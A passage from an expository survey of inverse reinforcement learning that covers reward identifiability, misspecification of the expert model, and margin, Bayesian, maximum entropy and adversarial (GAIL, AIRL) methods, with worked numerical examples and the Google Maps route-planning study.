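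Without an extra environment or a reason to expect a simple reward, we have only the feasible reward set to work with. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that rewards in this set can lead to different policies in a new environment. Picking one arbitrarily works only by luck, while planning for the worst of them can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the set, and derive formulas for it under three common models of the expert.

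The average depends on how the rewards are weighted. The obvious weighting, which draws each state's reward evenly from −1 to 1, favours some policies over others. In the three-state world, it makes always pressing "right" optimal a quarter of the time, although that is only one of eight deterministic policies. Lazzati and Metelli choose the bounded set so that no policy is favoured in this way. Averaging over that set is a reasonable compromise for someone who has to act, but it doesn't make the average reward any more likely to be the expert's.

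More data doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study entropy-regularised experts whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and that no method can do substantially better when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. But their error measure ignores differences between rewards that can't be inferred from behaviour. The estimate therefore converges quickly to the right set of equivalent rewards, but more demonstrations don't help to choose among them.

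### Separating what people want from how they plan

So far the observer has known how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. People forget things, put things off and misjudge risks, so an observer would also have to infer how they turn rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A person's planner includes all of their skill and biases. An explanation of their behaviour is then a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy.

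Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The usual response in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this preference doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
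2. A few lines of code can turn the policy into a pair that fits but explains nothing. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. A reasonable pair has to record how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies. The policy alone doesn't settle these questions, so a reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.
4. Reversing both parts of a reasonable pair gives another pair that fits. It takes hardly any extra code, but it attributes to the person the opposite of what they want.

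All of these explanations are available for the expert in the three-state world that always presses "right":

| Explanation | What the expert wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To be in Right | Makes the best plan |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Presses "right" whatever the reward |
| Greedy | To press "right" | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | Not to press "right" | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
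| Reversed | Not to be in Right | Makes the worst plan |

Swapping the buttons doesn't distinguish the first explanation from the last, because an expert that wants to be in Right and plans perfectly will switch to pressing "left", and so will one that hates being in Right and plans as badly as possible. The indifferent and greedy explanations can also fit the behaviour if they include a rule for each wiring. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider this problem worse than the ambiguities that observing the expert in more environments can resolve.

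In physics, it hardly matters which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with preferences, where explanations with identical predictions can still imply that a person wants different things. A machine that acted on the reversed explanation would try to keep the expert out of Right.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the reasonable pair could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short to write. That seems fair, because a language that can express the right answer in a single character has the answer built into it.

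Step 3 is easier to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, reminding people of the last digits of their social security number affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce such details. But the brain presumably produces behaviour by a process that involves goals and planning, and a description of that process might be the shortest description of the behaviour. In that case the reasonable pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, simplicity wouldn't favour it by much, and step 4 would be unaffected.

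People infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a few simple ones might be enough. The usual assumption in IRL, that the expert is nearly optimal, is also a normative assumption. It rules out the reversed explanation, but leaves open how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

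### When the model of the expert is wrong

Skalse and Abate have studied this question for the three most common models of the expert: optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational. Like an entropy-regularised expert, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses better actions more often, but it judges them by the optimal Q values, as if it would make no mistakes later. For each model, Skalse and Abate ask what an observer who assumes that model would infer if the expert actually behaved differently.

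*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification, the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds, and the entropy-regularised model is somewhere in between. Noise makes a model more tolerant. Suppose an expert takes the best action more often than any other, but not with the frequencies that the Boltzmann formula predicts. An observer who uses the formula will misjudge how much better the best action is than the others, but will still identify it in every state.

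None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) find the sensitivity to the discount factor somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose its value rather arbitrarily. The choice matters in the earlier three-state world because the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour depend on γ.

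In their 2024 study of sensitivity, they reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The difference is partly due to a stricter test. The earlier result about the Boltzmann model required only that the inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies. The later study uses a measure of distance between rewards that is 0 only if they rank all policies identically.

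Under this measure, a small change in behaviour can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a noisy expert in the three-state world slightly prefers Right and presses each button about half the time. An expert with an equally slight aversion to Right would behave almost identically, but because the measure ignores scale, it puts the two rewards as far apart as possible. If the preference is slight, mistaking one reward for the other does little harm. But an expert with a strong preference who chooses very noisily would behave the same way, and then the mistake would matter much more.

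In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues simulated experts with various biases known from psychology and found that using the wrong model of the expert could cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model improved. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it, and reported significant practical difficulties.

The researchers Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give everyday examples of such errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the observer may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords. If someone was unable to do something, an observer who believes they could have done it may infer that they were keen to avoid it.

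Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days, a model that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present. It never gives a high probability that Alice doesn't care.

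A reward function can predict behaviour well and still be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could do better, but it may do worse if some details of the plan are wrong. An algorithm that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong goal. Watching how the person works might reveal what the work is for, although Steinhardt and Evans doubt this would always be enough.

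### Imperfect experts and experts who are still learning

An alternative to modelling an expert's mistakes is to assume a limit on how much they reduce the expert's return. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators and assume a limit for each on how far their return falls below the best possible. The feasible set consists of the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

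Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the newcomer tries enough actions that nobody had tried before and has a tight enough limit. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come close to that of a perfect expert even if none of the demonstrators is nearly optimal, as long as their mistakes are varied enough. A bad demonstrator can be informative if the observer knows roughly how bad they are. By contrast, Kim and colleagues construct cases in which standard maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error however close the demonstrators come to being optimal.

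The method needs limits on how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal behaviour, and these are hard to set without already knowing something about the reward. A limit that is too tight can rule out the true reward. A constant reward also remains in the set of possible rewards however many demonstrators there are, so Kim and colleagues have to add further rules to exclude it.

An expert's mistakes may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches films of many genres before discovering they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as a settled preference will infer the wrong tastes.

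Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall per step, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner simply by assuming that the learner's most recent action in a given state is the best one there. In a task with a single state, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the guaranteed limit on the learner's.

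But the observer can't learn how much better the best action is. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers from the first evening and never changes. If thrillers are worth 1, the viewer has no regret whether comedies are worth 0 or 0.9. The observer can't tell which is true from these choices, although it matters a great deal on an evening when no thriller is available.

The observer can do better if the learner keeps making mistakes in a known way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that converge on the truth. The observer can infer the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, because the early, ill-informed choices affect these frequencies less as more choices are counted. The observer must know how noisy the learner is, and must also fix the sum of the rewards in advance because the frequencies depend only on the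 differences between rewards.

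## Choosing one reward: margins, Bayesian inference and maximum entropy

A system that acts on an inferred reward must settle on one plan, even though the feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers developed three ways of choosing. Margin methods choose a reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by as much as possible. Bayesian IRL gives every reward a probability. Maximum entropy IRL assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and picks the reward that best predicts the demonstrations.

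### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average. If w stands for the weights and μ(π) for the feature expectations of policy π, then

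average return of π = w · μ(π)

Each state in the three-state world can have its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.5, an expert who starts in Left and always presses "right" has feature expectations of 1 for Left, 0.5 for Middle and 0.5 for Right. An agent that starts in Left and always presses "left" has 2, 0 and 0.

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under any weights, including the true ones. If their feature expectations are close, their returns are close too. A learner can therefore perform as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants, provided that the features cover everything the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this fact. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for demonstrations, it alternates between two steps. It first finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the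 expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses RL to find the best policy for those weights. The algorithm stops once the margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.

Suppose the algorithm starts in the three-state world with the policy of always pressing "left". The expert's feature expectations minus that policy's are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the algorithm chooses weights in the proportions −2, 1 and 1. This reward is wrong, because it makes Middle as good as Right. But always pressing "right" is optimal under it, and if the RL step returns that policy, the margin drops to 0 and the algorithm stops. It has matched the expert using a false reward. (The RL step might instead return a policy that shuttles between Middle and Right, which is just as good under these weights. One more round then leads to the expert's policy.)

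In larger problems, the algorithm ends with a collection of policies. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies comes within ε of the expert's return, but nobody knows which one. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the algorithm can find the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's and draw a policy from it at random at the start of each run. The number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

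Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the driver left the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into any that were in the way. Collisions were equally frequent in these two styles, but their weight was 0.108 in the first and 0.009 in the second. The algorithm seems to have distinguished hitting cars as a goal from hitting them as a side effect, but the theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and Abbeel and Ng chose each policy by inspection.

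Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations. For example, if the only feature is the lane number, a driver who always keeps to lane 2 has the same average as one who spends half of all trips in lane 1 and half in lane 3. They also point out that margin methods struggle with imperfect experts, because there may be no reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

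### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and weighing them by the evidence. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood then specifies how probable the observed actions would be under each reward. Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann-rational model of the expert:

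P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ(s, b))

Here Q is the optimal action value under reward R, and α measures the observer's confidence that the expert chooses well. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every observed action, rescaled so that the total is 1.

Suppose an observer of the three-state world thinks that the rewards are equally likely to be (0, 0, 1) or (0.6, 0, 1), and sees the expert press "right" once in Left. With γ = 0.5, the Q of "right" is 0.25 higher than that of the other action under (0, 0, 1) and 0.1 lower under (0.6, 0, 1). If α is 1, the probability of (0, 0, 1) rises only from 50% to 54%. If α is 10, which means the observer trusts the expert more, it rises to 77%.

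The prior can include knowledge that doesn't come from behaviour. A prior concentrated near zero suits tasks in which most states have little or no reward. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, because whether a door is locked hardly affects the reward once the player has the treasure. They also prove that when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under one particular prior, so the program's preference for small rewards in effect acts as a prior.

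The posterior also shows how uncertain the learner should be about the reward. For any fixed policy, the return is a linear function of the rewards, so the policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The learner can therefore maximise its average return by computing the average reward and planning for it.

Computing that average is the difficult part. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of rewards in small random steps, spending more time where the posterior is high, and averages the rewards it visits. Each step requires finding the optimal policy for a new reward, although the previous policy is usually a good starting point. Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.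 *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduced the computation needed for each step and introduced the first algorithm of this sampling type for continuous states.

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the choice of likelihood has a large effect on the posterior, and that the true likelihood is unknown in IRL. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

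### Maximum entropy: the two-route example

Ziebart and colleagues keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's features, but apply it to a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Many distributions satisfy this requirement, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), where τ is a trajectory. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between trajectories beyond what matching the features requires.

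For a task without randomness in its dynamics, the solution is

P(τ) = e^(w · f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) lists the total of each feature along the trajectory, and w · f(τ) is therefore its return. Z is the sum of e^(w · f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights enter the calculation as Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that enforce the matching requirement, and they turn out to play the part of reward weights.

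Take a driver who can reach work by two routes, with returns of 2 and 1. The probability of the better route is

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

In the inverse problem, the returns are unknown, but the driver took route A on 73 of 100 recorded trips and route B on the other 27. The difference in return that makes this record most probable is log(73/27), or about 1.

The driver's consistency sets the scale of the rewards. A difference in reward of 1 means a 73% chance of taking route A, and a difference of 4.6 means a 99% chance. If the driver took route A every time, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, which is one reason to add a penalty for large weights.

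Different rewards can also produce the same difference in return. If route A is five minutes quicker but charges a toll, many combinations of dislike for driving and dislike for tolls give a difference of 1. Separating the two dislikes requires choices between other pairs of routes, in which time and tolls vary independently.

### Fitting the weights

With more routes and features, there is no such short formula, but a computer can climb towards the best weights. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

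L(w) = w · f_E − log Z(w)

where f_E is the average feature count in the expert's demonstrations. Differentiating log Z gives the average feature count that the model predicts, so the gradient is

∇L(w) = f_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

that is, the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert uses motorways more than the model predicts, the gradient raises the weight on motorways.

Suppose the two-route example has one feature, which is 1 for route A and 0 for route B. At a weight of 0, the model predicts route A half the time, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. With a step size of 4, the weight moves to 0.92, where the model predicts route A 71.5% of the time. The next steps take the weight to 0.98 and 0.99, and the gradient shrinks to nearly zero.

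When the dynamics are deterministic, L has no local maxima below the global one, so climbing it leads to the best weights. At those weights, the model's feature counts equal the expert's, so by Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, its reward equals the expert's under any weights on those features.

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a computer can't list them all. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues avoids the list by working state by state:

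1. Compute the average feature counts in the demonstrations, and choose starting weights.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task, computing for each state the sum of e^return over all the ways of continuing from there.
3. Give each action a probability equal to its share of that sum.
4. Work forwards from the starting state with these probabilities, computing how often the model expects to visit each state.
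5. Turn the visits into feature counts, subtract them from the expert's, and adjust the weights in the direction of the difference.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the difference is small.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum entropy method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each of over 300,000 road segments by features such as road type, speed and number of lanes, then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips not used in training. For 53.0% of these trips, the model's most likely route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's. The figure was 50.8% for a model based on the Bayesian likelihood, 46.6% for a margin method and 43.1% for choosing the fastest route.

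The method doesn't need the reward to be linear. Gleave and Toyer show that a neural network can replace the weighted sum if the gradient uses the network's derivatives instead of feature counts. The feature-matching argument no longer applies, but they report that the method still appears to work well in practice.

### When the dynamics are random

With random dynamics, the probability of a trajectory depends on chance as well as on the agent's choices. The obvious extension multiplies e^return by the probability of each random event along the way. Ziebart and colleagues used this as an approximation, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how the approximation fails when randomness affects behaviour substantially.

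Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a return of 1, or a mountain pass that is clear half the time, with a return of 3, and otherwise leads to a crash, with a return of −100. The safe road gets a weight of e¹ = 2.7, a clear pass gets 0.5 × e³ = 10.0, and the crash gets almost zero. The model therefore predicts a clear pass on 79% of trips, although no driver can find the pass clear more than half the time, because it weights outcomes as if the driver could choose between them.

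The mistake also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose drivers sensibly take the safe road 99% of the time. If the observer already knows the returns of the safe road and the crash, the model can fit this behaviour only by giving a clear pass a return of about −2.9. The observer would conclude that drivers dislike the pass itself, when they actually dislike the risk of a crash.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy to maximise. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes each one. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this removes a bonus that the original version gave for entering parts of the world where events are unpredictable. The resulting expert is the entropy-regularised one from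 the discussion of ambiguity, with a bonus of weight 1. Its values satisfy a softened Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σ_a e^(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The expert takes action a with probability e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The Bellman equation changes only in that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. On the mountain pass, the causal version averages the two returns before taking the exponential. The pass has a Q of −48.5 and the safe road has a Q of 1, so the probability of taking the pass is almost zero. The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's. The two versions agree when the dynamics have no randomness.

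In the three-state world with rewards (0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.5, this expert presses "right" 54% of the time in Left, 67% in Middle and 63% in Right. If the reward in Right is 10 instead of 1, the expert presses "right" 92% of the time in Left and over 99% in the other two states. An observer who fits the model to a nearly perfect expert will therefore infer large rewards.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal version on five deliberately noisy recordings of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. They inferred a cost function from the recordings and computed the best controller for it, which did better than the recorded flights under the true cost function. A controller from a margin method performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

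Rawat and Rust show that economists' models of dynamic discrete choice, under their usual assumption about unobserved influences, give the same formula for choice probabilities. Machine learning researchers still use the maximum entropy principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, which model very large populations whose members respond to the population's overall behaviour.

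Both passes of the algorithm need the dynamics and a list of states, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Later methods estimate the gradient from samples instead, and adversarial IRL does so by training a classifier.

### What the exponential assumption gets wrong

The exponential form gives every possible trajectory some probability, so a single mistake doesn't rule out the true reward. It also makes the gradient easy to interpret. But it assumes that people make mistakes in a specific way, and that assumption can be false in at least three ways.

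The maximum entropy model's predictions depend on how many trajectories there are. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian likelihood, which compares actions one junction at a time, gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others. They consider this a fault, because routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. Their argument is convincing if the three routes are really different. But if the two that share a stretch differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would probably see two options, and giving half to the separate route is the better prediction.

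Loops cause a more extreme version of this problem. Suppose a driver at a junction can drive round either of two blocks and come back, losing c units of reward each time. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n such loops, each with a weight of e^(−nc). If c is below log 2, or about 0.69, the total weight over all n is infinite and the model has no valid probabilities.

The model also assumes that a given difference in return always changes the odds of a choice by the same amount. Saving a minute changes the odds as much on a five-hour trip as on a ten-minute one, though a driver is much less likely to notice it on the longer trip. The model also treats mistakes as random, so when people make the same mistake every time, as in the earlier example of procrastination, it tends to infer a preference.

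### Route planning in Google Maps

The Google Maps figures given earlier come from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes and colleagues. The road network has about 200 million states, and the training trips were taken by people using the app's navigation over two weeks. Many of them were presumably following routes that Google Maps had suggested, so the data may partly reflect those suggestions.

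For route planning, inferring a reward has a practical advantage over copying drivers. A policy has to specify which way to go at each junction for every destination, whereas a reward needs only one number per road segment, which Google can compute in advance and pass to a fast route-search program.

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Their algorithm considers every way of continuing from the driver's route for the first H steps, as maximum entropy IRL does, and after that only the single best route. It is a margin method when H is 0, the Bayesian model of action choice when H is 1, and maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit. The best setting was H = 10, which was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy IRL and trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating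 further ahead. A finite H also prevents the problem with loops, which disrupted training with maximum entropy IRL.

They compared the methods by the share of driving trips in nine test cities for which the predicted route matched the driver's exactly:

| Method | Linear reward | Best reward tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
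| Margin method | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Bayesian likelihood | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Barnes and colleagues' method | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer rewards, which include a separate parameter for every road segment, add about five or six percentage points to each IRL method. With this much data, that matters more than the choice between the Bayesian and maximum entropy models, which makes almost no difference.

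Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative increase of about 16%. This is the lower end of the 16–24% relative improvement mentioned earlier. The upper end is for mopeds and scooters, for which worldwide data were not available. The gains over the next-best IRL method were only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. These results measure agreement with the routes people took, which is not quite the same as satisfaction with those routes.

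Some of the 360 million parameters correct errors in the map rather than describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improves the recommended routes, but the large reward doesn't mean that drivers especially like that segment.

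## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: how it works

Without the dynamics and a list of states, a maximum entropy learner has to estimate its model's predictions by sampling from the best policy for the current reward. That policy changes whenever the reward changes.

Adversarial IRL trains one policy alongside the reward, so that the policy stays close to optimal for the current reward. It combines an earlier way of sampling trajectories with adversarial training, an idea from image generation.

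### Estimating the prediction from samples

In maximum entropy IRL, Z, the sum of e^return over all possible trajectories, is difficult to compute. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes a method called guided cost learning, which estimates Z by importance sampling. The learner samples trajectories from a policy, divides e^return for each trajectory by q(τ), the probability that the policy produces it, and averages the results. Dividing by q(τ) keeps trajectories that the policy produces often from counting too much.

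In the earlier example of two routes with returns of 2 and 1, Z is 7.39 + 2.72, or about 10.1. A sampler that takes route A half the time estimates Z as 14.8 from each trip on A and 5.4 from each trip on B, which average 10.1. A sampler that takes route A only 1% of the time is also right on average, but 82% of its batches of 20 trips would miss route A and estimate Z as 2.7. The ideal sampler takes route A 73% of the time, which is the probability the model assigns to that route, and every trip then gives an estimate of 10.1.

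Guided cost learning therefore alternates between using the samples to improve the reward and using RL to move the sampler towards the policy that the new reward implies. It also mixes the expert's demonstrations into the samples, so that they include good trajectories before the sampler has learned to produce them.

### Generative adversarial networks

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other. The generator produces artificial data, such as images. The discriminator receives both real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

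Suppose an example x has probability p(x) in the real data and q(x) under the generator. The discriminator's average score for x is p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is highest when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The generator does best when q equals p, and D is then ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training converges to this point if the generator can represent any distribution and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every step, but this guarantee does not extend to real networks.

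The formula also implies that D/(1 − D) = p/q. Anyone who knows q can therefore work out p from a good discriminator. The generators that produce images usually can't supply q, but a policy can, because it consists of probabilities. Finn and colleagues accordingly fill in q with its known value and leave the discriminator to learn only p. For p they use the maximum entropy model, e^return/Z, which gives

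D(τ) = (e^R(τ)/Z) / (e^R(τ)/Z + q(τ))

where R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under the learned reward. They prove that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning. The Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate, and adjusting the reward to classify better moves it in the direction of the maximum entropy gradient. The generator's objective is to earn a high return while keeping its choices random, which is also the sampler's objective. So training a classifier to tell the expert from the learner is a way of doing maximum entropy IRL.

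Finn and colleagues presented this as theory. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it learned poorly, which they attribute to judging whole trajectories at once. Small differences in the probability of each action multiply over a trajectory. If an expert is 10% more likely than the learner to take each of 100 actions, it is about 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. A discriminator can then identify which of them produced a trajectory with near certainty, but its output gives the learner little information about which steps to change.

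### GAIL: imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner that only has to imitate the expert should infer a reward. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted amount of time it spends taking each action in each state. Different policies that visit every state have different occupancy measures.

Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum causal entropy IRL can choose any reward, running RL on the reward it finds gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward is only a Lagrange multiplier that enforces this match, so an algorithm can try to match the occupancy measures directly.

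Matching the demonstrations exactly would be a mistake when there are few of them, because it would forbid every action the expert happened not to take in them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) reduces a smoother measure of the difference between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and using RL to make the policy's actions look more like the expert's. In most of Ho and Ermon's harder simulated tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance even with few demonstrations. It needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward.

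GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. If training succeeds, the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's, so the discriminator outputs ½ for every action in every state. A reward computed from that output is constant, so every policy is optimal under it. Earlier in training, the reward is higher for some actions than for others, but only because the learner at that point takes them less often than the expert does.

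### The AIRL discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, applies Finn and colleagues' discriminator to single steps:

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the learner's current probability of taking action a in state s. Only f has to be learned, usually by a neural network.

The policy receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. Since 1 − D = π/(e^f + π), the two denominators cancel:

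log D − log(1 − D) = log(e^f / π) = f − log π

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so training the policy on this reward is entropy-regularised RL, with f as the reward and a bonus of weight 1 for randomness.

At the optimum, the learner's policy equals the expert's policy π_E and D is ½ everywhere. That requires e^f = π_E, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). An entropy-regularised expert takes action a with probability e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which means that

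f(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Researchers call this difference the advantage. It measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state in which the expert takes it.

A single choice shows how this works. Suppose an expert presses "right" 73% of the time and "left" 27% of the time, and the discriminator is always the best possible one for the current learner. Then f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for "right" and log 0.27 = −1.31 for "left", whatever the learner does. The other quantities depend on the learner:

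| Learner's chance of pressing "right" | D for "right" | D for "left" | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.73 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| 73% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The learner gets more reward for whichever button it presses too rarely, until it presses "right" 73% of the time and both buttons give the same reward. D then has the same value for both buttons, which is the problem with GAIL, but f is still higher for "right" by log(73/27), or about 1. Maximum entropy IRL inferred the same difference in return from the driver's 100 trips.

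In a task with several states, the best f changes during training because it also includes the logarithm of how many times more often the expert visits a state than the learner does. This term becomes zero once the two visit every state equally often.

However, the advantage is a poor reward in other environments. It gives each action a score based on how often the expert takes it, so it is little more than a copy of the expert's policy. If somebody swaps the buttons, f still favours "right". The shaped reward that failed the earlier button-swap test was also an advantage, computed for an expert that makes no mistakes.

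### Separating the reward from the shaping

To obtain a reward that survives such changes, Fu and colleagues build f from two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the estimate of the reward, and the other two terms are a shaping term with h as its potential. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form:

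Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This suggests that g will recover r and that h will recover V, each up to a constant.

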